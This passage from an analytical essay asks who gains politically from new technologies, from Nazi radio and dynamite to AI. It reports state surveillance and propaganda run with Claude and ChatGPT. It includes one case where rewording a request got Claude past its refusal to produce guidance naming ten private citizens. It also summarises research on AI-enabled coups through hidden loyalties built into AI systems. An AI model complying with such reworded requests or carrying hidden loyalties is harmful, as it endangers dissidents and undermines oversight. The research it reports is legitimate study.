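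In the cases that go against these conditions, the security forces declined to use force or withdrew after using it. Egypt's army announced that it would not use force against the protesters, and East Germany's police held back in Leipzig. In Kyiv, the police shot dozens of people in February 2014 and then withdrew from the city centre, and Yanukovych left the same night. Chokepoints, records and informers affect what a government can block and what it knows, but they can't make its officers obey. The loyalty of the security forces may matter more than any of the six conditions, and it has little to do with technology.

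### What people wanted and what rulers needed

The best evidence on grievance comes from Africa, where the same phones increased protest only when the economy slowed.

The effect of organisation is harder to test. South Korea's unions and opposition parties succeeded, while the leaderless crowd in Istanbul's Gezi Park mostly failed. But young Nepalis with little formal organisation brought down a government, and Sudan's well-organised professionals lost to the generals.

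Rulers should find it harder to ban a technology they need. Egypt had no domestic substitute for the internet and ended its shutdown after five days. Iran had a partial substitute, and its second blackout of 2026 lasted about twelve weeks.

Tsarist Russia shows that a ruler can badly need a technology and still resist it. In *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (2011), Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin extend their argument about Ottoman printing to Russian industry. In their model, new technology reduces the risk that a foreign enemy will overthrow the ruler, so Russia's defeat in the Crimean War in 1856 should have been a strong reason to industrialise. But many government officials were nobles who made their money from farming, and industry threatened their position. The government accepted large-scale industrialisation only in the last two decades of the nineteenth century, after the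 bureaucracy had come to depend less on landowners.

The Ottoman sultans seem to have made a similar choice about printing, which is more widely available than factories. Dittmar and Seabold found in *New media and competition* that European cities grew faster where printers produced more material for teaching business skills, so the sultans probably gave up something valuable.

### Radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

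The six conditions came from studying these five technologies, so they should fit them fairly well. A fairer test is whether they also explain who gained from other technologies. Radio is a good first case because receivers were cheap but few people could broadcast. In Germany around 1930, a monthly licence cost about as much as two hours of skilled work, and listeners heard what the state allowed on air.

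German radio avoided politics until 1929. Then the government of the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded in 1919, started broadcasting pro-government political news and kept the Nazis off the air almost completely. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations. In the five weeks before the March election, Nazi officials appeared on the radio 28 times, compared with four times in the previous ten years.

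Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, measured what difference this made. They calculated signal strength in 958 districts from the transmitters' position and power and the terrain, then compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with better and worse reception.

While the Weimar government controlled radio news, radio hurt the Nazis. The party won 18.2% of the vote in September 1930, and the economists estimate that it would have won 22.3% without radio. After Hitler took control, the effect reversed. The Nazis won 43.9% in March 1933, and would have won an estimated 41.0% without radio. The 2.9-point difference was about a quarter of what the party had gained since November 1932.

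This is the strongest evidence that control of a chokepoint matters. The listeners and transmitters were mostly the same in January and March, but different people were choosing the programmes. The Nazis were also arresting Communists and attacking Social Democrats' meetings, but they did so in districts with poor reception too. Reception had no effect on votes held before the stations carried politics, so the later effect probably doesn't just reflect existing differences between districts.

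Still, radio did not decide either election. The Nazis' share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.2% in 1930 despite hostile broadcasts, and they would have been by far the largest party in March 1933 even without radio.

The Weimar government had also made the takeover easier. In the second half of 1932, it centralized control of the regional broadcasters under the interior ministry and ordered them all to carry a daily government hour. It built this system to defend itself, and Hitler inherited it within months.

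Even when the Nazis had complete control of the radio, the effect of their propaganda depended on what listeners already believed, as a challenger's does. Later in the 1930s, their broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of anti-Semitism. One sign of such a history was that townspeople had massacred Jews during the Black Death, nearly 600 years earlier. Where there was little anti-Semitism, Adena and colleagues found that the propaganda backfired, reducing both deportations of Jews and anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper.

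### Radio in Rwanda

In April 1994, after someone shot down the president's plane, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized the government and organised the killing of the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 Tutsis died in about three months. A popular radio station, RTLM, urged Hutus to take part and made clear that the authorities would not punish those who did.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared Rwandan villages that could receive the radio station RTLM with villages where hills blocked the signal. Rwandan courts later prosecuted about 509,000 people for violence during the genocide, and the study used these prosecutions to count participants in each village. It attributes the participation of about 51,000 of them, or 10%, to RTLM. Receiving the much less extreme national station made no difference, so the result depends on what RTLM broadcast.

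The station seems to have worked largely through organised groups. It brought an estimated 22,000 people into the militias, about 6,000 because their own village could receive the broadcasts and the other 16,000 because neighbouring villages could. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

These numbers are less certain than they look, because the study had to infer the effect on people from the effect on places. A village could receive the signal without anyone there owning a radio or listening to it.

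Controlling RTLM, the main source of news, helped the government kill but was little help against a rebel army led by Tutsi exiles. The rebels defeated the government in July 1994, and the station stopped broadcasting as they took over.

### Did dynamite and the Kalashnikov win power?

Orwell thought cheap weapons gave ordinary people a chance against their rulers. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes between closed innovation, in which governments restrict a technology to experts, and open innovation, in which anyone can buy and adapt it. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of closed innovation, and dynamite is an example of open innovation.

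Nearly all the conditions favoured challengers in the case of dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 for mining and construction. In Oregon it sold for 36 cents a pound. Rival firms soon made as many as 125 varieties, according to *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of Cronin's book *Power to the People*. Governments were reluctant to restrict dynamite because mines and railways depended on it. It also left no record of who had used it.

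Anarchists and other revolutionaries used explosives to kill or injure thousands of people. According to a War on the Rocks book review, the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings happened within 150 miles of an explosives factory. This suggests that supply mattered, though factories also tended to be near industrial cities, where many anarchists lived.

These groups gained the means to do harm but not power. The Russian group Narodnaya Volya, or People's Will, tried several times to kill Tsar Alexander II with dynamite and killed him with a thrown bomb in 1881. The tsar had just approved a plan to let elected representatives advise on new laws. His son dropped the plan and gave the police wider powers.

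Armies probably gained more from Nobel's work than the bombers did. Dynamite was unsuitable for long-range guns, so armies had little use for it, but Nobel's blasting cap and a later explosive, ballistite, made modern artillery possible.

The Kalashnikov assault rifle, or AK-47, is more likely to have changed who rules. It began as a closed technology. The Soviet army adopted it in the late 1940s, and Stalin kept it secret even from his allies. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, shared it to win support abroad, and factories in China, Egypt and eastern Europe were soon making it. Yugoslavia copied it without permission.

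Rebels then began to win more often. Law and colleagues cite Cronin's figures from a large database of wars, which show that rebels won 34.9% of the time between 1900 and 1949, and 55% after 1950. Cronin thinks the rifle was an important reason but not the only one.

*Rage Against the Machines* (2009) explains the same trend differently, arguing that governments lost more often because their armies became mechanised after the First World War. Soldiers who travel in vehicles spend less time among local people and learn less from them. If so, the armies' loss of local knowledge mattered more than what rebels could buy. After 1950, European empires were also giving up their colonies, and the superpowers were arming groups that fought their enemies.

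More recent history makes it unlikely that the rifle was the main cause. Kalashnikovs are still cheap and plentiful, but in Erica Chenoweth's data only 8% of the violent campaigns of the 2010s succeeded. Chenoweth's criteria for counting campaigns differ from those of the database Cronin used, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a fall that large is hard to explain if cheap rifles were the main reason earlier campaigns succeeded.

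The rebels who did win usually had much more than rifles. Mozambique's flag shows a Kalashnikov in memory of the war against Portuguese rule, but Frelimo, the movement that fought that war, also had thousands of fighters, bases in Tanzania, and other Soviet and Chinese weapons. It took power in 1975, after Portuguese officers who were tired of colonial wars overthrew their own government. Again, the loyalty of the state's soldiers mattered at least as much as the challengers' equipment.

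Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, objects that Cronin pays too little attention to what states do with new technology. Another reviewer, Jennifer Spindel, notes that cheap weapons may no longer be as anonymous as dynamite was. Nobel did not know who was using his invention, but drones from the Chinese company DJI sent their location back to the manufacturer on every flight. The US military stopped using them in 2017. A rebel group that buys the same drone may be revealing its location to the company, and perhaps to a government.

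### The trouble with famous cases

Avant also asked why the book concentrated on dynamite and the Kalashnikov. Cronin replied that it was meant to explain why two standout weapons had such large effects, not to survey a random sample of weapons. The book also covers explosives that failed to spread, such as guncotton. This selection is a reasonable way to study why weapons spread, but it can't show how often a cheap weapon changes who rules.

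The same problem affects the comparison of printing, encryption, cameras, phones and social media. People study these technologies because they already suspect them of having changed politics. Millions of Americans bought citizens' band radios in the 1970s and could talk to strangers miles away, but hardly anyone asks whether this weakened the government. A list of every cheap technology that spread widely might show that neither side usually gained much.

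There are also too few cases to separate the conditions. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only five rows. The conditions also tend to occur together. China, for example, has domestic platforms, detailed records and a capable police force, so its experience can't show which of them matters most. Myanmar is more informative because its army can cut the internet whenever it likes but has lost control of much of the country. That suggests a chokepoint is worth little without the capacity to act.

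The most trustworthy results come from studies in which one condition changed and most others stayed the same. They support the view that it matters who controls the chokepoint (German radio), whether people have a grievance (African recessions) and whether suppliers compete (the deaths of German printers). The evidence on the other three conditions (state capacity, records and the ruler's needs) comes mainly from comparing countries that differ in many other ways. State capacity could still be the most important of the six, since it helps to explain so many of the cases, but nobody has isolated its effect as well.

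Most of these studies also cover short periods. The main result on VK, for example, concerns protests on a single weekend, when the site was about five years old. A study of printing that ended five years after Gutenberg's Bible went on sale would have stopped in 1460. It would have covered a few printers in and around Mainz, whose early products included indulgences, certificates the Church sold to people who wanted less punishment for their sins. Such a study might have concluded that the press was good for the Church, decades before Luther attacked indulgences in 1517.

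## Who has gained from AI so far?

ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, so any conclusion about AI's political effects is provisional. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which look for misuse of their own products and publish some of the cases they find. They can describe in detail what people tried to do, but usually can't see whether it worked. So far, the best-documented gains have gone to governments, especially in surveillance, where AI does work that used to need a large staff.

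### What it costs to read a million messages

Governments have long collected more data than they could read. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that after Edward Snowden's leaks the NSA struggled to justify its mass data collection to Congress. The agency had spent billions of dollars and could show only that the system had helped catch one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab.

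To use people's messages against them, a government has to obtain the messages, translate them if necessary, find the few that matter, work out who wrote them and then act against those people. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, mainly reduce the work in the middle steps. A model can translate each message, label its topic and the writer's apparent politics and location, and combine the results into a file on each person. Officers then read only the highest-ranked files.

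A rough estimate shows how much this could save. Suppose the police have a million messages of about 30 words each, and an officer who costs $10 an hour takes 15 seconds to read each one and record a judgement. The whole job would take about 4,170 hours, more than two years' work for one person, and cost about $41,700.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word, so a 30-word message is about 40 tokens long. If the police send 25 messages at a time with 500 tokens of instructions, the instructions add 20 tokens per message. The model writes a 20-token judgement on each. Anthropic launched its small Haiku 4.5 model in October 2025 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. At those prices, judging a million messages would cost $60 for reading and $100 for writing, or $160 in all.

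The police would still want to check the results, though a government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people could skip this step. If the model flags 1% of the messages and an officer spends a minute on each, checking costs about $1,670, ten times as much as running the model. But the total is still only about $1,830, or 4% of the original cost.

This estimate leaves out the work of obtaining the messages and the people needed to make arrests. A language model can't read a message that the police have only in encrypted form, unless the weaknesses that AI recently found in cryptography lead to practical attacks. Hacking phones, at the $8,000 each that NSO once charged, costs vastly more than reading what is on them. AI should therefore help governments most with public posts and with records that phone companies already hold, and the known cases mostly fit this.

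### From teams of analysts to one office

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers surveillance operations that used the company's model, Claude, between January and July 2026. In one, an Iranian security unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and exile accounts to monitor. An officer reading at the speed assumed above would have needed about four months to read the tweets.

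In China, an office that gathers intelligence on religious groups once employed many teams of analysts. With Claude, a single office was producing thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of the banned Falun Gong movement, and its files had a space for anything that could be used as leverage over the person. The monthly figure counts all investigations, including any that were full of mistakes. Some other uses were modest. A second Chinese operation automatically turned foreign news into briefings for officials, but it handled only about 15 to 30 articles a day, few enough for one person to read.

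In Mali, AI did the work of engineers rather than analysts. One consultant, probably based in the capital, used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. It covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise a voice when the speaker changes SIM card, flag people who use encryption or VPNs, and guess who is meeting in secret. It also produces a file on any phone number without a court order, though Malian law requires one for some of these records. Pakistan and Myanmar bought their internet monitoring equipment from a specialised foreign company, but in Mali one person with a Claude subscription did much of the engineering.

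Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the finished system runs on other AI models installed in Mali, so the ban did not stop it. In *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Axios, 2026), Jacob Klein, who leads the company's work on such threats, said other users had also moved to openly available models when Anthropic hindered them. He thought AI was making surveillance cheaper without much changing whom governments target.

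Claude's refusals made some difference, but not reliably. Claude refused when a user linked to the Chinese police asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After the user reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens and suggested measures such as intercepting them before they could petition the authorities. China's Golden Shield Project had already automated part of this work.

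Language models are useful to censors too. A keyword filter misses posts that avoid forbidden words, but a model can detect indirect criticism. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, apparently meant for a model that would flag sensitive posts. One example contained no obvious criticism, but it told a story about losing power and used the proverb "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter". The leak did not reveal who had built the system or how widely it was used.

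Democracies also use AI surveillance. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found the same features that make abuse easier in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected large differences. For example, police used administrative records, and staff did not carry out the human checks properly. Six hand-picked systems can't show how common such abuse is, but they suggest that elections alone don't prevent it.

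### Following people abroad

Governments also use digital tools to intimidate critics who have left the country. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) examines cases of this kind that Anthropic had found. Exiles leave a lot of information on social media and their organisations' websites. Governments used to need linguists and trained analysts to turn this into a useful file on someone, but AI can now do part of that work.

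In one operation, a Chinese-speaking user who knew no Arabic targeted Uyghurs in Syria, some of whom had joined the new Syrian army. The user gave Claude conversations copied from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and had it look for people who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in the cause. People with relatives still in China's Xinjiang region were especially useful, because Chinese police could pressure those relatives. Claude then drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and helped the user offer money for information about the Uyghur units.

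Recruiting an informer used to take an officer months, whereas one AI user's attempt, reported by Anthropic, took days. Anthropic did not report that anyone agreed to be recruited. It thought the user was probably a contractor for Chinese state security, but had low confidence in this.

A Chinese state security bureau also used Claude to find the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Pundyk and colleagues point out that there is no evidence this led to an attack, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community. But surveillance can do harm without an attack. In the same researchers' earlier interviews, exiles said that digital threats left them afraid and isolated, and that some had censored themselves or given up campaigning.

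People rarely find out that they are in these files. Google and Apple warn their own users about attacks by governments, but a Uyghur in Syria whose messages someone pasted into Claude is not an Anthropic customer. Pundyk and colleagues therefore want AI companies to warn whole communities, in languages they understand.

AI has not replaced the people in China's biggest known campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a ChatGPT user who was editing progress reports on this police effort, which involved at least hundreds of staff. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, the police seem to have gone ahead without its help.

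### Propaganda that few people saw

Writing propaganda with a language model costs even less than reading messages with one, but getting people to look at the propaganda is harder. Investigators use the Breakout Scale to rate how far a campaign spread, from 1, for material that stays within one community on one platform, to 6. Anthropic and OpenAI rated these campaigns themselves, so small differences between the scores may not mean much.

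| Campaign | What the operators did | Whom it served | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts | Wrote tweets in batches of 50 that were meant to look spontaneous | Apparently the government | 1 |
| French advertising agency | Published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Paying clients | 2 |
| Iranian comments | Wrote batches of comments for social media | Unknown | 2 |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Made up at least 300 stories for videos | A party out of power | 3 |
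| Iranian fake journalists | Placed nearly 100 articles in real publications | Unknown | 4 |
| Central African radio | Scripted daily broadcasts on an FM station | Russia and the local government | 4 |
| Russian front in Latin America | Ran a fake research centre and forged documents | Apparently Russia | 5 |

The number of articles had little to do with how far a campaign spread. The French agency wrote by far the most articles but reached almost nobody, while the campaigns rated 4 or 5 all got their material into established media. Anthropic likewise found the largest genuine audiences where state broadcasters carried the material. OpenAI (2025) reports that an X account from an earlier Russian campaign had 172 followers in August 2025, and that none of its posts had more than four retweets. The campaign's YouTube videos had about 255,000 views, but nobody seems to have shared them or cited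 them in the media.

OpenAI described the Latin American and Iranian campaigns in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Latin American campaign was the first that OpenAI had rated 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operators said in internal reports that they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed many Poles during the Second World War. Newspapers in Peru and Poland covered the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded.

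AI contributed little to this. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their bosses, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and some of the reports claimed credit for events the operators had nothing to do with. They also used it to forge documents. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

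AI probably helped the Iranian operators more. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English-language articles about the US-Iran conflict. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago they would have struggled much more to write English that real publications would accept. One publication that ran their articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many people read the articles. The operators' social media comments got few likes or replies.

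The Breakout Scale measures how widely a story spreads but not whether it persuades anyone, so even the campaign rated 5 may not have changed any Peruvians' opinions of Ukraine.

### What challengers have done with AI

Of the nine influence campaigns in Anthropic's report, two served movements that were out of power, and both relied on deception. One person in rural Bangladesh used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to invent stories that favoured the Awami League, the party of the ousted prime minister Sheikh Hasina. The operator targeted villagers who could not read well, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no sign that the party was involved.

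The other campaign had links to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Its operators had an AI system study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to chat with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. They also collected profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest records. Anthropic rated this campaign's reach at only 2, but the profiles could put those people in serious danger if the Iranian government obtained them.

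Private individuals can now compile such files on a scale that once required an organisation. Anthropic describes one hacker who broke into at least 14 organisations and used AI to combine the stolen data with older leaks. The result was a hidden website where anyone could look up members and supporters of a political movement by name.

Challengers have also used AI more openly, though several of the best-known cases are from before 2025. In December 2023 the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, played supporters a speech based on notes he had sent from prison, in an AI copy of his voice. Candidates the party backed won more seats than any other group in the election two months later, but its rivals formed the government. Khan was already very popular, so the speech may have made little difference.

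After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, the authorities arrested journalists, and a group of news outlets began using two AI-generated presenters so that no reporter had to appear on screen. In Chicago, journalists trained a program to search thousands of police misconduct files for complaints about missing-person cases, and their investigation won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024. The BBC reported that a few friends in Nepal used ChatGPT and other AI tools in 2025 to make about 50 clips about corruption and politicians' rich children. Many people made similar videos without AI, so the uprising there probably didn't depend on it.

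These cases are too few to show that AI has shifted power towards challengers anywhere. They are also a poor guide to how much challengers use AI, because AI companies' investigators look for people who break the companies' rules. An activist who asks a chatbot to translate a leaked contract or explain how to secure a phone doesn't break them. Activists also have good reason to keep quiet about their methods. They very likely use AI for translation and drafting, as so many other people do, so evidence is probably scarce more because little research has been done than because activists rarely use AI.

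Some government use is also missing from the record. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China, Russia or Iran, and the officials they caught using them had got round the restriction. A police force that runs a Chinese model on its own computers would not appear in either company's reports.

### Who controls the chatbot?

Chatbots can be very persuasive when they argue openly. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This could help poor campaigns more than rich ones, because a campaign that can't afford canvassers might be able to afford a chatbot.

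Secret persuasion seems to work much less well than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

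This seems to help challengers, who can argue openly as well as anyone, but they have to get people to start the conversation. Most of the students in Beijing who received free access to foreign news did not seek it out, and a chatbot from a banned party might be just as easy to ignore. A government that controls a popular chatbot already has an audience. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot that the government has secretly slanted, and it shifts each person's opinion by 1 point. To produce the same total shift, challengers would need about 480,000 people to complete an open conversation, assuming both effects last equally long.

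The experiment also tested only one policy for two months. Nobody knows what years of slanted answers on every subject would do, or whether people would notice and stop trusting the chatbot. A government may gain more from what a chatbot leaves out than from slanted answers. Since August 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot declines to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Mobile internet reduced trust in governments only where it was uncensored, so people who get their answers from censored chatbots may not learn enough to distrust their government.

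Whoever runs a chatbot can read what people type into it. Iranian officials told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were, and OpenAI caught the Russians partly through their reports to their bosses. A company that answered to the police could identify dissidents the same way, from the questions they ask.

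## Would wide access to advanced AI favour challengers?

Governments appear to have gained more from AI than challengers have, but mostly from systems weaker than the ones companies are now building. Whether more capable AI would help challengers depends partly on what kind of access they have. They might use a model through a company's website, download one and run it, or own enough computers to run thousands of copies, which very few people will ever be able to do.

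### Chokepoints and records

When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude, the model runs on the company's computers. The company can close the account, and a court can order it to hand over what the person typed. End-to-end encryption protects the content of WhatsApp messages from such an order, but it doesn't protect questions to these models, because the computer that runs the model has to read a question to answer it.

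Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. Lambert's 2026 Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, distinguishes this from open source, which also requires the developer to release the training data and code. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out that users can run an open-weight model privately and that its developer can't change it or shut it down. Similarly, nobody could recall the encryption program PGP. The same freedom also helps governments such as Mali's, whose surveillance system survived Anthropic's ban.

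| Form of access | Who can cut it off | Who holds records of its use | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's service | The company, or a government that can give it orders | The company | Almost anyone |
| An open-weight model on the user's own machine | Nobody, unless they take the machine | The user | Almost anyone for small models, organisations for the largest |
| A large data centre | Its owner, the state and, over time, the makers of its chips | Its owner | Governments and large companies |

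In practice the first two rows overlap. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. A protest movement that wanted to use it would probably have to rent computers, and the rental company would know who was paying and could switch the machines off.

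Smaller models avoid this problem but are less capable. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the best models.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight models' scores on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears.

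The gap is wider for hacking skills. In October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had earlier estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a government with access to them could be further ahead. Still, the gap between public models is much shorter than the three or four years for which GCHQ alone had public-key encryption.

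Competition between suppliers, another of the six conditions, probably keeps the gap short. Chinese and American companies are releasing model weights, so neither government can cut off the supply on its own. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

But competition among AI developers could end more easily than it could among German printers. Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP by himself, while training a leading AI model takes an enormous number of chips. If the few companies that can afford this stopped publishing their weights, there would be no new leading open models. The models already released would remain beyond anyone's control, but they would fall further behind each month.

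### Why the same model does not give equal power

Suppose a protest movement and the government it opposes use the same model, and each copy costs $2 an hour to run. The movement spends $10,000 a month, enough to run about seven copies day and night. The government spends $10 million a month, enough for about 6,800. It can assign a copy to each of the movement's 6,800 most active members to read everything that person posts.

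How much it helps to run more copies of an AI depends on the task. Someone who wants to understand a new law or find the false figures in a set of election results needs one good answer, and extra copies add almost nothing, so challengers would be nearly equal to states on such tasks. Surveillance takes more copies as a government watches more people. More copies also help with hacking, because they can search more software for flaws.

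Challengers could make up some of the difference if they had enough supporters. A million people running small models on their phones would together have far more copies than the government in this example. But those copies would be weaker, and their owners would have to agree on how to use them.

The government can also use its copies of an AI model to analyse tax files, phone records and police camera footage, and it can make arrests. A challenger with an equally good model may learn exactly who rigged an election and still have no way to remove them.

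### State capacity, grievance and what rulers need

AI could do some of the work that a weak state lacks the staff to do. It should help most where a government has plenty of police but too few analysts, and least where it has too few police to act on the analysis.

AI could also make challengers better organised, for instance by keeping accounts or summarising what thousands of members want. Ana might learn within an hour that most of the crowd in the square would accept a recount, but she still couldn't promise the mayor that they would go home.

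AI could increase or reduce people's grievances. In Africa, phones increased protest when the economy slowed, so if AI put many people out of work, it might give them both a reason to protest and better means of organising. It might instead reduce grievances by improving public services and making entertainment more absorbing. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

Rulers' need for AI protects challengers less than their need for the internet did, because a ministry or a factory can use AI without the public having it. In Egypt, economic need protected the internet because businesses needed their customers to be online too. Rulers will also find AI hard to give up, because their armies and economies will need it, but they could give advanced models to officials and approved companies and offer everyone else a censored chatbot.

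### What happens if rulers need fewer people?

The loyalty of soldiers and police often mattered more than any of the six conditions, and AI might also make that loyalty less important. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. If AI could do their work, a very small group might take over a country, even an established democracy.

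They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons until nobody could stop them.

Security forces have sometimes held back from suppressing protests. East German forces stood by in Leipzig, and police in Belgrade ignored an order to fire. But Iranian forces killed thousands of people in January 2026. Human soldiers are therefore an unreliable check on a ruler, though losing that check would still be serious.

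AI may not be able to do all the work of repression. Language models can already replace many of the people who read messages and write files. Drones can kill people, but searching flats, guarding prisoners and clearing a square without a massacre still require officers.

However, a ruler might not need to replace everyone. Suppose it takes 20,000 police to hold a capital, and only 4,000 of them would obey an order to shoot. The ruler could then lose the city. But if AI took over enough of the watching, planning and paperwork for 4,000 officers to hold it, the ruler could stay in power even if the other 16,000 refused. This could happen well before robots can do a police officer's job. Chinese police forces have moved slightly in this direction, since those that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers.

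Workers could lose influence in a similar way. South Korea's unions could threaten a general strike because the economy would stop without their members. If AI ran much of the economy, a strike would hurt the government less, and so would losing the taxes that workers pay. Governments funded mainly by oil already depend less on taxing their people.

The argument also assumes that the AI would obey. Developers could train military systems to refuse illegal orders, and these systems might refuse more consistently than frightened conscripts. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules requiring such refusals, audits for hidden loyalties, and buying from several suppliers. But a leader who wants to give illegal orders may have the authority to remove these rules.

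Finally, a small group could dominate only if nobody else had comparable AI. Open-weight models a few months behind would seem to prevent that, but a few months could matter much more if AI speeds up research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can do research to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. If progress were ten times faster, a 93-day lag would be equivalent to about two and a half years at the old pace. They think progress would be slower where it depends on expensive experiments. Building factories and drones should also be slower, so a lead in software would not immediately become a lead in weapons.

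MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and to keep the best AI available to many parties within each country. They think this has to happen early, which seems right because a group that already had an overwhelming lead would have little reason to share it.

National projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could make the problem worse. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a system able to defeat foreign armies would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, and that a race to build one would encourage them to work in secret. They assume the military advantage because they aim to show that people who believe in it should not want a race. Their warning about domestic power therefore depends on that assumption.

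### A company that refused the Pentagon

If soldiers and analysts can no longer refuse, the companies that supply the AI might refuse instead. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the clearest test so far. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

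Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's head, ordered it to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused. On 3 March he declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

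Anthropic sued. A federal court in California ruled in its favour over a parallel measure, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over its contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), and that American companies would risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

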